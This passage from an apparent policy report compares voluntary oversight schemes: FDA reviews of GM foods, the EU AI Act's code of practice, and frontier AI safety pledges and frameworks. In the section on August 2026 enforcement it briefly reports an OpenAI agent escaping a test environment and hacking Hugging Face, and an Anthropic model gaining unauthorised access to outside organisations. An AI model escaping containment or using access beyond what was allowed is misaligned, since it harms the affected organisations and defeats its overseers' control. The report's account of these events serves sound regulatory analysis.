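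Calgene was one of the first developers to use the voluntary review, for its Flavr Savr tomato. According to FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), the company had added a gene for an enzyme that gives resistance to two antibiotics used in medicine. The consultation ended in 1994 with formal approval of the enzyme as a food additive, but most later consultations have ended with only a letter.

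The FDA issued a standard procedure in 1996, which FDA (1997) revised slightly. It works as follows.

1. The developer may meet FDA staff to discuss which safety data they will want. A company that has already taken a similar crop through the process can skip this step.
2. The developer tests the food. It checks whether the added gene comes from a plant that causes allergies, whether the new protein resembles known allergens or toxins, and how quickly the protein breaks down in simulated digestive fluid. It also compares the crop's nutrients with those of the ordinary variety.
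3. The developer sends the FDA a summary of its results.
4. A team that includes a molecular biologist, a toxicologist and a nutritionist reviews the summary and asks for more data if it needs them.
5. The FDA writes to the developer that it has no further questions, and reminds it that it remains responsible for selling safe and lawful food.

In 2002 FDA officials said the process usually took 18 months to three years, according to GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods*. The agency posts its letter online with a memo summarising the review. In the early years it disclosed a consultation only after completing it, so a developer that abandoned a crop avoided publicity. Outsiders can request the developer's submission under freedom of information law, and most of those who did were competitors.

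### How many developers took part

By January 2001 the FDA had completed about 45 consultations, with 11 companies and three universities. The agency believed every developer with a GM food on the American market had consulted it first. The American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025) puts the total at about 200 and says "nearly all" GM crops sold for food have been through the process.

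Neither source checks a list of foods on sale against a list of consultations, but the FDA's statement is credible because the agency made it while proposing to make notification compulsory, and full voluntary uptake weakened the case for doing so. A developer would also have struggled to sell a GM crop unnoticed, since the Department of Agriculture controlled where anyone could plant one until it granted an exemption. The FDA was less sure that it would hear about imported foods.

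### Why they took part

The easiest explanation to check is that the review cost developers little. The FDA asked five firms what a submission required, and the three that answered gave figures averaging 150 hours at $78 an hour, or $11,700. Factories in Project XL had spent about 30 times as much on negotiation. The $11,700 excludes the safety tests, but developers needed most of that information anyway, because selling unsafe food is illegal. The biotechnology industry's trade association told the FDA that its members did not find the requests for information "unduly burdensome", though it wanted faster reviews (BIO, 2017).

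A developer can start consulting the FDA while it is still developing the crop, so the review doesn't necessarily delay the launch. If the crop had to stay off the market for two years during the review, the delay could cost the developer much more than the paperwork.

When a consultation costs little, a developer still needs a reason to join, but a very small one is enough. Suppose a crop would earn its developer $10 million. Spending $11,700 on a consultation is worthwhile if the FDA's letter raises the chance of selling the crop by about 0.12 percentage points. Any of the other explanations could plausibly account for a benefit that small, so they are hard to tell apart.

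One reason developers consulted the FDA is its power over food already on sale. The agency can have unsafe food seized, and can seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution against the seller. A developer that wrongly judges a new protein to be no different from ordinary food may be selling an unapproved additive, and a consultation lets it find out beforehand. But the same law covers crops from traditional breeding, which the FDA has not routinely reviewed, so legal power can't have been enough by itself. The FDA had also asked GM developers to consult it, and they had more reason than traditional breeders to be unsure how the law applied to them.

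The FDA also had power over device makers, but that power discouraged them from volunteering. Timing probably explains the difference. An inspector may find a fault in a factory that is already earning money, whereas a crop developer consults the FDA before it has sold anything. The developer also knows its own results before it submits them. One company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans meant for animal feed, found that people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the soybeans, and dropped the project before submitting anything to the FDA. Developers that reached the final stage could therefore expect to pass.

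Buyers probably influenced developers too. GAO reported that the FDA's letter is "generally helpful to companies in marketing their product". The American Seed Trade Association says that contact with the FDA gives confidence to the "value chain", meaning the businesses that handle a crop between the seed company and the shopper. Grain from many farms ends up in the same silo, so a food company has reason to care about every variety its suppliers accept. But these are general remarks by an auditor and a trade body. Neither gives an example of a buyer rejecting a crop because it had no letter, so the size of buyers' influence is unknown. Government purchasing could put similar pressure on AI developers.

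Export markets clearly influenced the industry as a whole, because exporters had good reason to avoid any variety with an uncertain status. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of an unauthorised GM rice had got into ordinary American rice. Several countries then refused American shipments, putting at risk exports worth $1.3 billion, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008). But a letter from the FDA doesn't replace an importing country's own approval, and the seed association claims only that dealing with the FDA brings "a degree of international credibility".

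The range of crops helps a little to separate these explanations. By 2002 developers had consulted the FDA about squash, cantaloupe and tomatoes as well as corn and soybeans. FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* includes apples, potatoes and another tomato. Grain exporters have no interest in whether a tomato has an FDA letter, so the grain export trade can't explain why nearly every developer used the review.

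Developers may also have wanted to reassure the public, which would explain why they used the review for vegetables as well as grain. When the FDA held three public meetings on GM food in 1999, it received more than 35,000 written comments, many of them worried about its approach. A developer would therefore want to say that the FDA had looked at its product. There were also so few developers that any who skipped the review would have stood out, as a firm does in Grossman's argument about disclosure when it stays silent after its rivals have published. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as buyer pressure does, though again nobody has measured it.

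### Summaries in place of raw data

Critics have objected more to how the FDA handles the submissions than to the level of participation. Officials at one large biotechnology company told GAO that the company produces three levels of safety data for each crop: the raw results, a full interpretation, and a summary of that interpretation. The FDA had read the summaries and sometimes the interpretations, but never the raw results. GAO also found that the agency's memos on the first 50 GM foods did not clearly give the scientific reasons for its decisions.

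The consumer group CSPI wanted a different system. In its *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*, CSPI scientist Gurian-Sherman argues that the public should trust GM foods only if the government formally approves them after a thorough and open review. The FDA's letter falls well short of that, because in it the agency states only that it has no more questions about the developer's own assessment.

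The FDA replied to GAO that submitting false data is a crime, that its team of specialists would generally notice problems, and that competitors who requested the files would quickly spot mistakes. It said it had written the memos for internal use, but it accepted GAO's recommendations to check raw data at random and to explain its decisions better.

FDA staff did sometimes catch errors from a summary. One company assumed that only a certain segment of DNA had entered its tomato. The FDA asked for proof, and the company's tests showed that more had gone in, which led to further safety analysis. Officials said companies had always supplied the extra data the agency requested. Such requests can catch honest mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only a summary is poorly placed to detect results the developer has left out.

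A stricter review might have drawn fewer volunteers, because it would have taken longer and found more problems. Random checks would not necessarily have reduced participation much, since the companies already had the raw data on file and said it was easy to provide.

### The rule the FDA never finished

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling a GM food. It acknowledged that the voluntary system had worked so far, but worried that a company could still bypass it, that foreign developers might not know or care about it, and that more ambitious genetic changes would raise harder safety questions. The requirement would have cost developers little. The FDA estimated that the extra paperwork would cost firms already consulting it between $16,604 and $67,444 a year in total, and a developer that would otherwise have stayed away about $21,400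 per crop.

The FDA told GAO in 2002 that it might finish the rule as early as fiscal year 2003. It had not done so by July 2008, when officials said the rule might no longer be necessary because the voluntary process was working well. Consultation is still voluntary. The agency had planned for 20 notices a year, but Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Guidance on Foods Made from Genome Edited Plants* (2024) reports fewer than ten consultations a year.

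The proposed rule itself probably did not drive developers to consult, because uptake was nearly complete before the FDA proposed it and stayed high after the agency lost interest. A vaguer fear of stricter regulation may have played a part throughout, since consumer groups had been asking for compulsory notification since the 1992 policy. High uptake also benefited developers by giving the FDA a reason to leave the system alone. Similarly, in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, early voluntary effort by firms makes legislation less likely.

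### Gene-edited crops and a lighter route

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any genes from another species. Breeders could eventually have produced some of these plants by traditional methods. Grain buyers and importing countries therefore have less reason to demand a special review of them, although the rules differ from country to country.

The FDA completed its first consultation on a gene-edited plant, a soybean with altered oil, in February 2019 (FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*). Five years later it issued FDA's *Foods Derived from Plants Produced Using Genome Editing* (2024), which offers developers two voluntary routes. It recommends a full consultation if the edit does any of the following:

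- makes a protein closely resemble a known allergen
- raises the level of a toxin or another harmful component by more than a negligible amount
- changes the food's nutritional value by more than a negligible amount
- changes how people use the plant or the food
- adds genes that do not occur naturally in the species, or leaves extra copies of the plant's own genes.

For other edited crops, the FDA suggests a "premarket meeting". The law firm Sidley describes this as a significantly shortened process in *FDA New Guidance Confirms FDA Pathway to Market for Foods* (2024). The agency has since invited developers to request a meeting even when an edit leaves extra copies of the plant's own genes.

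| | Consultation | Premarket meeting |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | A summary of its safety assessment | A slide presentation, which can rely on published science |
| Time taken | 18 months to three years, by the FDA's 2002 estimate | A 90-minute meeting, with about four to eight months from request to public listing |
| What the developer receives | A letter saying that the FDA has no further questions | A listing on the FDA's website and a copy of an internal memo |

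The meeting requires less from the developer than a full consultation, but it also leaves the developer with less to show a buyer. The FDA does not evaluate the safety assessment, and it may end the meeting by recommending a full consultation, which the developer can refuse.

An early version of the inventory in FDA's *Premarket Meetings Regarding Food from Genome Edited Plants* lists one meeting, held in August 2024 with Pairwise about 21 versions of its less pungent mustard greens. Corteva's *Regulatory and Stakeholder Outreach Status* records another in February 2026, about corn with added disease resistance. There have probably been a few more, since the seed association based its 2025 guide partly on its members' experience of such meetings.

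These numbers are too small to show whether uptake fell as pressure from buyers and export markets weakened. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many developers skipped the consultation. Corteva's corn was outside the Department of Agriculture's biotechnology rules and exempt from the EPA's, so a similar crop could reach the market without appearing on the government lists that make a GM crop hard to hide. Many edited varieties are also still in development, and their developers have no reason to consult the FDA yet.

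The two companies known to have had meetings don't settle the matter either. Corteva sells into the corn trade, where grain buyers and foreign markets still matter. Pairwise's greens are a salad vegetable, for which that pressure is presumably weak, yet Pairwise went to the FDA. The lighter route also complicates the comparison, because it made volunteering easier for developers of the same crops that were under less pressure. Matching a list of the edited foods on sale against the FDA's two inventories would measure uptake directly. If it showed that developers of edited vegetables were skipping the FDA while developers of edited corn and soybeans were not, that would be the first good evidence that pressure from the grain trade had kept uptake high.

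## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

An AI developer that declines the European Union's code of practice must still explain to the regulator how it meets its legal duties, whereas a crop developer that skips the FDA's consultation must still sell safe food but doesn't have to show the agency its evidence before selling it.

### The law and the code

The duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2025 they have applied to any company that puts a new general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the European market. The company must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

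Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among its examples. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the code. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

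These duties are broad, and the code supplies the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They worked through more than 1,600 written submissions, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters:

- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model
- Copyright, which offers practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy
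- Safety and Security, which concerns only the developers of the most advanced models.

The safety chapter requires the most work. A signatory writes a safety framework for judging whether a model is too risky. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards where they are not. It must also protect the model from theft, report its findings to the AI Office before release, and report serious incidents afterwards.

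Some of the chapter is very specific. Commitment 8, for example, requires a signatory to assign four separate responsibilities for risk within the company: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret this commitment and includes a detailed checklist.

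### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the code may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not make the company immune. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow official European technical standards, and signatories can use the code until those standards exist.

Signing brings some practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and will trust them more for being open about what they do. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, if signatories had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Act. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026,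 and signatories can now be fined like anyone else. The code also gives them no protection from private lawsuits, such as a claim by an author whose books a company used for training.

A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Commission's formal guidelines set out much the same position, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

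Because of the gap analysis, a company can refuse to sign the code but can't easily ignore it. The AI Office seems to use the code as its benchmark for all companies, including those that haven't signed. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters "another way".

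A company saves much less by refusing to sign the code because the Act's legal duties still apply. Suppose a developer would spend €20 million a year following the code, or €14 million meeting the Act's duties by its own methods. Without the Act, declining the code would save the full €20 million. Under the Act, declining saves €6 million, minus what the developer must spend to justify its methods and answer extra requests. If that costs €7 million, signing is cheaper.

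Fines could change the calculation further. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. Nobody yet knows whether signing makes the maximum fine less likely, but if it reduced the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, signing would be worth €3 million to that company.

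### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was slightly shorter.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
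| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers |

It isn't clear why the list shrank. Some signatories may have withdrawn, which they can do at any time, but companies may also have merged, or the Commission may have corrected the list. The large companies that Kroet named, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were all still on the list.

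The uptake rate depends heavily on which companies count as eligible. Of eight well-known American and European developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI), seven signed the safety chapter. Including the three Chinese companies in the table lowers the rate to seven of 11, or 64 per cent. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed, which is true on either count.

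The absence of the Chinese developers is hard to interpret. The Act applies to them if they put models on the European market, and they can sign at any time because the code has no deadline. They may object to giving documents to a foreign regulator, or they may earn too little in Europe to think the work worthwhile. Unlike Meta, they don't seem to have announced a decision, so the evidence doesn't support counting them as having refused.

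### The reasons companies gave

Meta announced its refusal eight days after the Commission published the code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes two reasons from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer: the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers", and it included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, Kaplan also said that Meta had "carefully reviewed" the code, so its refusal was a considered decision.

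The Commission disputes the second reason, saying the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The law firm Paul Weiss also notes in its summary that the code isn't legally binding. This seems right in law, but Meta's complaint has some force in practice. If the Commission judges signatories by whether they follow the code, signing gives it a more detailed standard to hold them to. A company that manages risk well but doesn't divide responsibility in the four ways the code requires would then have a problem that it might not have had under the Act alone.

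Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty was a fair description of the code, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to sign. More than a year after publication, the Commission still thought Commitment 8 needed a report to explain it. But a company that refuses also faces uncertainty, because it doesn't know what else the AI Office will accept as adequate. Upstart had a similar difficulty when American regulators would not say which results were acceptable for a lending model. Meta may have preferred to argue only about the meaning of the Act, which binds it anyway, rather than about the code as well.

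xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew a distinction that Meta did not. It said it supported the safety chapter but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Its partial signature is useful evidence, because it shows that at least one developer found the chapter with the most work in it more acceptable than the shorter ones. Cost alone can't explain that choice. The copyright chapter asks signatories to respect websites' instructions about automated copying, among other things, and such commitments could restrict the data a company can train on. xAI must now prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

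Companies that signed also had reservations. Google signed and said it hoped the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. These are worries about lock-in, transaction cost and disclosure.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more positive. He told Reuters that the company would probably sign, and he welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry" (the report is reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Signatories can now discuss how to apply the code with the AI Office, in a formal taskforce that the Office chairs. For a company that expects the Office to supervise it for years, early influence over how vague measures are interpreted could be worth more than any reduction in paperwork.

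Sorting these concerns by the terms of the decision formula shows that a company has something to lose on either side.

| | If the developer signs | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction cost | It must carry out the code's detailed measures | It must devise its own measures and show that they satisfy the Act |
| Disclosure risk | It gives the AI Office the reports that the code requires | It must still report its measures, and may get more requests for information and access |
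| Lock-in | It must keep to the code, but may withdraw at any time | It may change its methods as long as they still satisfy the Act |
| Uncertainty | It doesn't know how strictly the AI Office will read the code | It doesn't know which other methods the AI Office will accept |

For an ordinary pledge, the right-hand column would contain almost nothing except any harm to the company's reputation. Lock-in is also milder than the code's length suggests, because the AI Office will review the text at least every two years and signatories can decide whether to sign the new version. But withdrawing would be conspicuous, and the company would then have to justify its methods, as Meta must.

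### What changed in August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself or have others test them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the main rules. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission will normally hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

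The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in July 2026, did not change these powers. It postponed the rules for particular uses of AI classed as "high-risk", such as those in education or migration, to December 2027 and August 2028. The code applies instead to companies that supply general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted before the amendment passed that the delay would not directly affect the powers over model developers, and Cornelißen confirms that those powers took effect on schedule.

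The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says it may use its formal powers where the talks prove insufficient.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

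Virkkunen said that some advanced developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This resembles the promised advantage of signing, but the Commission chose the recipients, whom it did not name, by how much they had been talking to the AI Office. A signatory that stopped responding to the AI Office could therefore have received a request, and a non-signatory such as Meta could have avoided one by cooperating informally.

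Serious incidents soon drew attention to two signatories. During the summer an OpenAI agent, a model that can act on its own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent both developers requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny (2026), *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

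These requests show that signing the code did not stop the AI Office from asking hard questions when something went wrong. That doesn't mean signing was a mistake, since the companies would have had the same duty to report serious incidents if they had refused.

### What refusal has cost Meta

Meta has faced no publicly known penalty for refusing to sign the code. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct. By early December there was still no sign of a fine against any model developer, whether or not it had signed. Meta may have spent more than its rivals on lawyers and received more questions in private, as the Commission had warned, but neither Meta nor the Commission has said so.

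Public disclosures don't show a clear gap between Meta and the signatories either. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data, and in July 2026 it set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Microsoft describes changes to its internal governance and risk management. Meta had published its own safety framework in February 2025, five months before the code appeared, so having a public framework doesn't distinguish the signatories from Meta. Most of the detailed evidence goes to the AI Office, so outsiders can't judge whether signatories test their models more thoroughly than Meta does.

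Meta has also been willing to cooperate with the AI Office on marking AI-generated content. In July 2026 it joined Google in promising to adopt and develop tools for this, and said it would work with the Office to keep the approach "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful". Separate rules in the Act cover such content and have their own voluntary code, which more than 180 organisations have signed. That number is not comparable with the 22 in the table, because far more organisations use AI to generate content than train general-purpose models. Meta's promise suggests that it objected to the general-purpose AI code, or to its timing, more than to dealing with the AI Office.

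Four months is a short time for enforcement to produce a penalty. Some of Meta's older models don't have to comply until August 2027, and the AI Office has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November it joined other groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter (summarised by Uuk). They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

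That capacity matters for uptake as well as for safety. If the AI Office can't check whether Meta's own methods are adequate, Meta avoids the code's detailed measures with little consequence, and other developers may wonder why they signed. Unlike the sponsor of a pledge, the Office can still legally require Meta to produce documents, open its models to testing and reduce a risk, exactly as it can with OpenAI. Meta's refusal gives the Commission more work but doesn't exempt the company from the rules.

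## Pledges by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A company that refuses to sign the European code of practice must still comply with the AI Act, but one that refuses a pledge usually takes on no duty. Frontier developers have signed most pledges anyway. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept them, because the governments that collected the signatures rarely arranged for anyone to check.

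### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two commitments concerned safety. The companies would test their models for dangerous abilities by attacking or misusing them ("red-teaming"), and share what they learned about risks. Two concerned security. The companies would protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four were meant to earn public trust. The companies would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

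Companies could sign the White House commitments without changing anything they were already selling. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

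In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations, and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

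The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. If each had awarded points at random half the time, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. For example, it was hard to decide what a company must do to fulfil a promise of "advancing privacy".

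The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Scores varied as much between promises as between companies.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
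| Test for every type of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The average of 22.9 per cent given in the study's results section must be wrong, because no company scored above two thirds, and five scores of two thirds with 11 zeros would average only 21 per cent.) They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies whose models produced no sound or images passed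 automatically.

### Early signers and late signers

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. They suggest that the commitments fitted the July group's business better.

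The scores support that explanation. Six of the seven July signers had the six highest scores, and they were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. Several of the September signers mainly used other companies' models or sold services to developers, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their work. The White House had approached the leading developers first, with terms that suited them, so signing early probably didn't make a company more diligent.

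### What the scores leave out

Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and still scored close to zero on them. Secrecy would be sensible for some security measures, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights might help a thief. But at least one company publicly met each indicator on weight security, so companies could safely disclose something.

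The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. OpenAI's 83 per cent means that it published evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators, which doesn't establish that it kept 83 per cent of its promises. Nor do the scores show whether the pledge changed a company's behaviour, since the researchers didn't compare practices before and after signing.

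### The Seoul commitments

The terms of the next major pledge were easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later. The group was unusually international, with companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, France, Canada and South Korea as well as the United States.

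Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable, and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. If the company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds.

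Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and many of the others published theirs just before the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists new documents from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, along with updates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published at least a draft by about that time. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not. By the end of 2025 the research organisation METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, two of which had joined after Seoul. The 12 make up 60 per cent of the 20 signatories but include all of the large American developers.

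A fixed date seems to have helped, as it did when Canada set one for the medical device audit. But unlike Canada, the sponsors of the Seoul commitments could not penalise a company that missed the date.

### Accusations of broken promises

xAI met the deadline with a draft. It applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without one. The final version appeared in August, six months after the Paris summit. The lateness is not in dispute, though it is debatable whether the February draft had satisfied the commitment in the meantime.

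The accusation against Google depended more on interpretation. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and about three weeks later it published a first safety report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its safety checks on the model had included outside testers. The commitments call for public transparency, but they set no deadline for publishing results and make exceptions for sensitive information, so Google could argue that it had kept to the wording. The parliamentarians' complaint was still reasonable given the purpose of the pledge, since a report published after release can't inform anyone's decision about the release.

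Wildeford argues that such pledges have some force even without penalties. A government that sees companies backslide may legislate. Courts may also consider common industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers test for a danger and one does not, a person harmed by that developer's model could cite the others' frameworks in court. This would make refusing to sign less attractive, because a company could face the industry's standard in a lawsuit even if it had never agreed to it. So far this is mainly a legal theory, not an established line of cases about frontier models.

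### How developers revise their frameworks

Companies can rewrite their frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and developers have done so. OpenAI added a provision in April 2025 saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's changes in February 2026 went further.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capabilities. For instance, a model able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon would need stronger security and tighter controls on use. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, regardless of what other companies did.

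The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it is ahead of its rivals and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

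Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped its policy would encourage similar promises from other companies and, eventually, laws, but governments had moved slowly. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Without government help, one company might be unable to achieve some of the security Anthropic had planned for the most capable models. And if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

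This last reason is a harder problem than the free riding in Dawson and Segerson's model of two polluting firms, where a single volunteer could still meet the whole target at its own expense. A developer that pauses alone may achieve little, because a rival will soon release a model just as dangerous. Wildeford compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies would benefit from caution but each gains by abandoning it.

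Anthropic's argument is coherent, and revising a promise openly, with published reasons, is better than quietly breaking it. But competition between developers was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. The revised promise also no longer binds Anthropic in a close race, which is when a developer is most tempted to take risks. In 2025 Google similarly withdrew its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical situation.

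This freedom to revise probably helps to explain why so many companies were willing to publish frameworks at all.

### What California and New York made compulsory

California turned part of this practice into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to do the following:

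- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law also protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. A developer may revise its framework but must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. California thus requires companies to have a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content.

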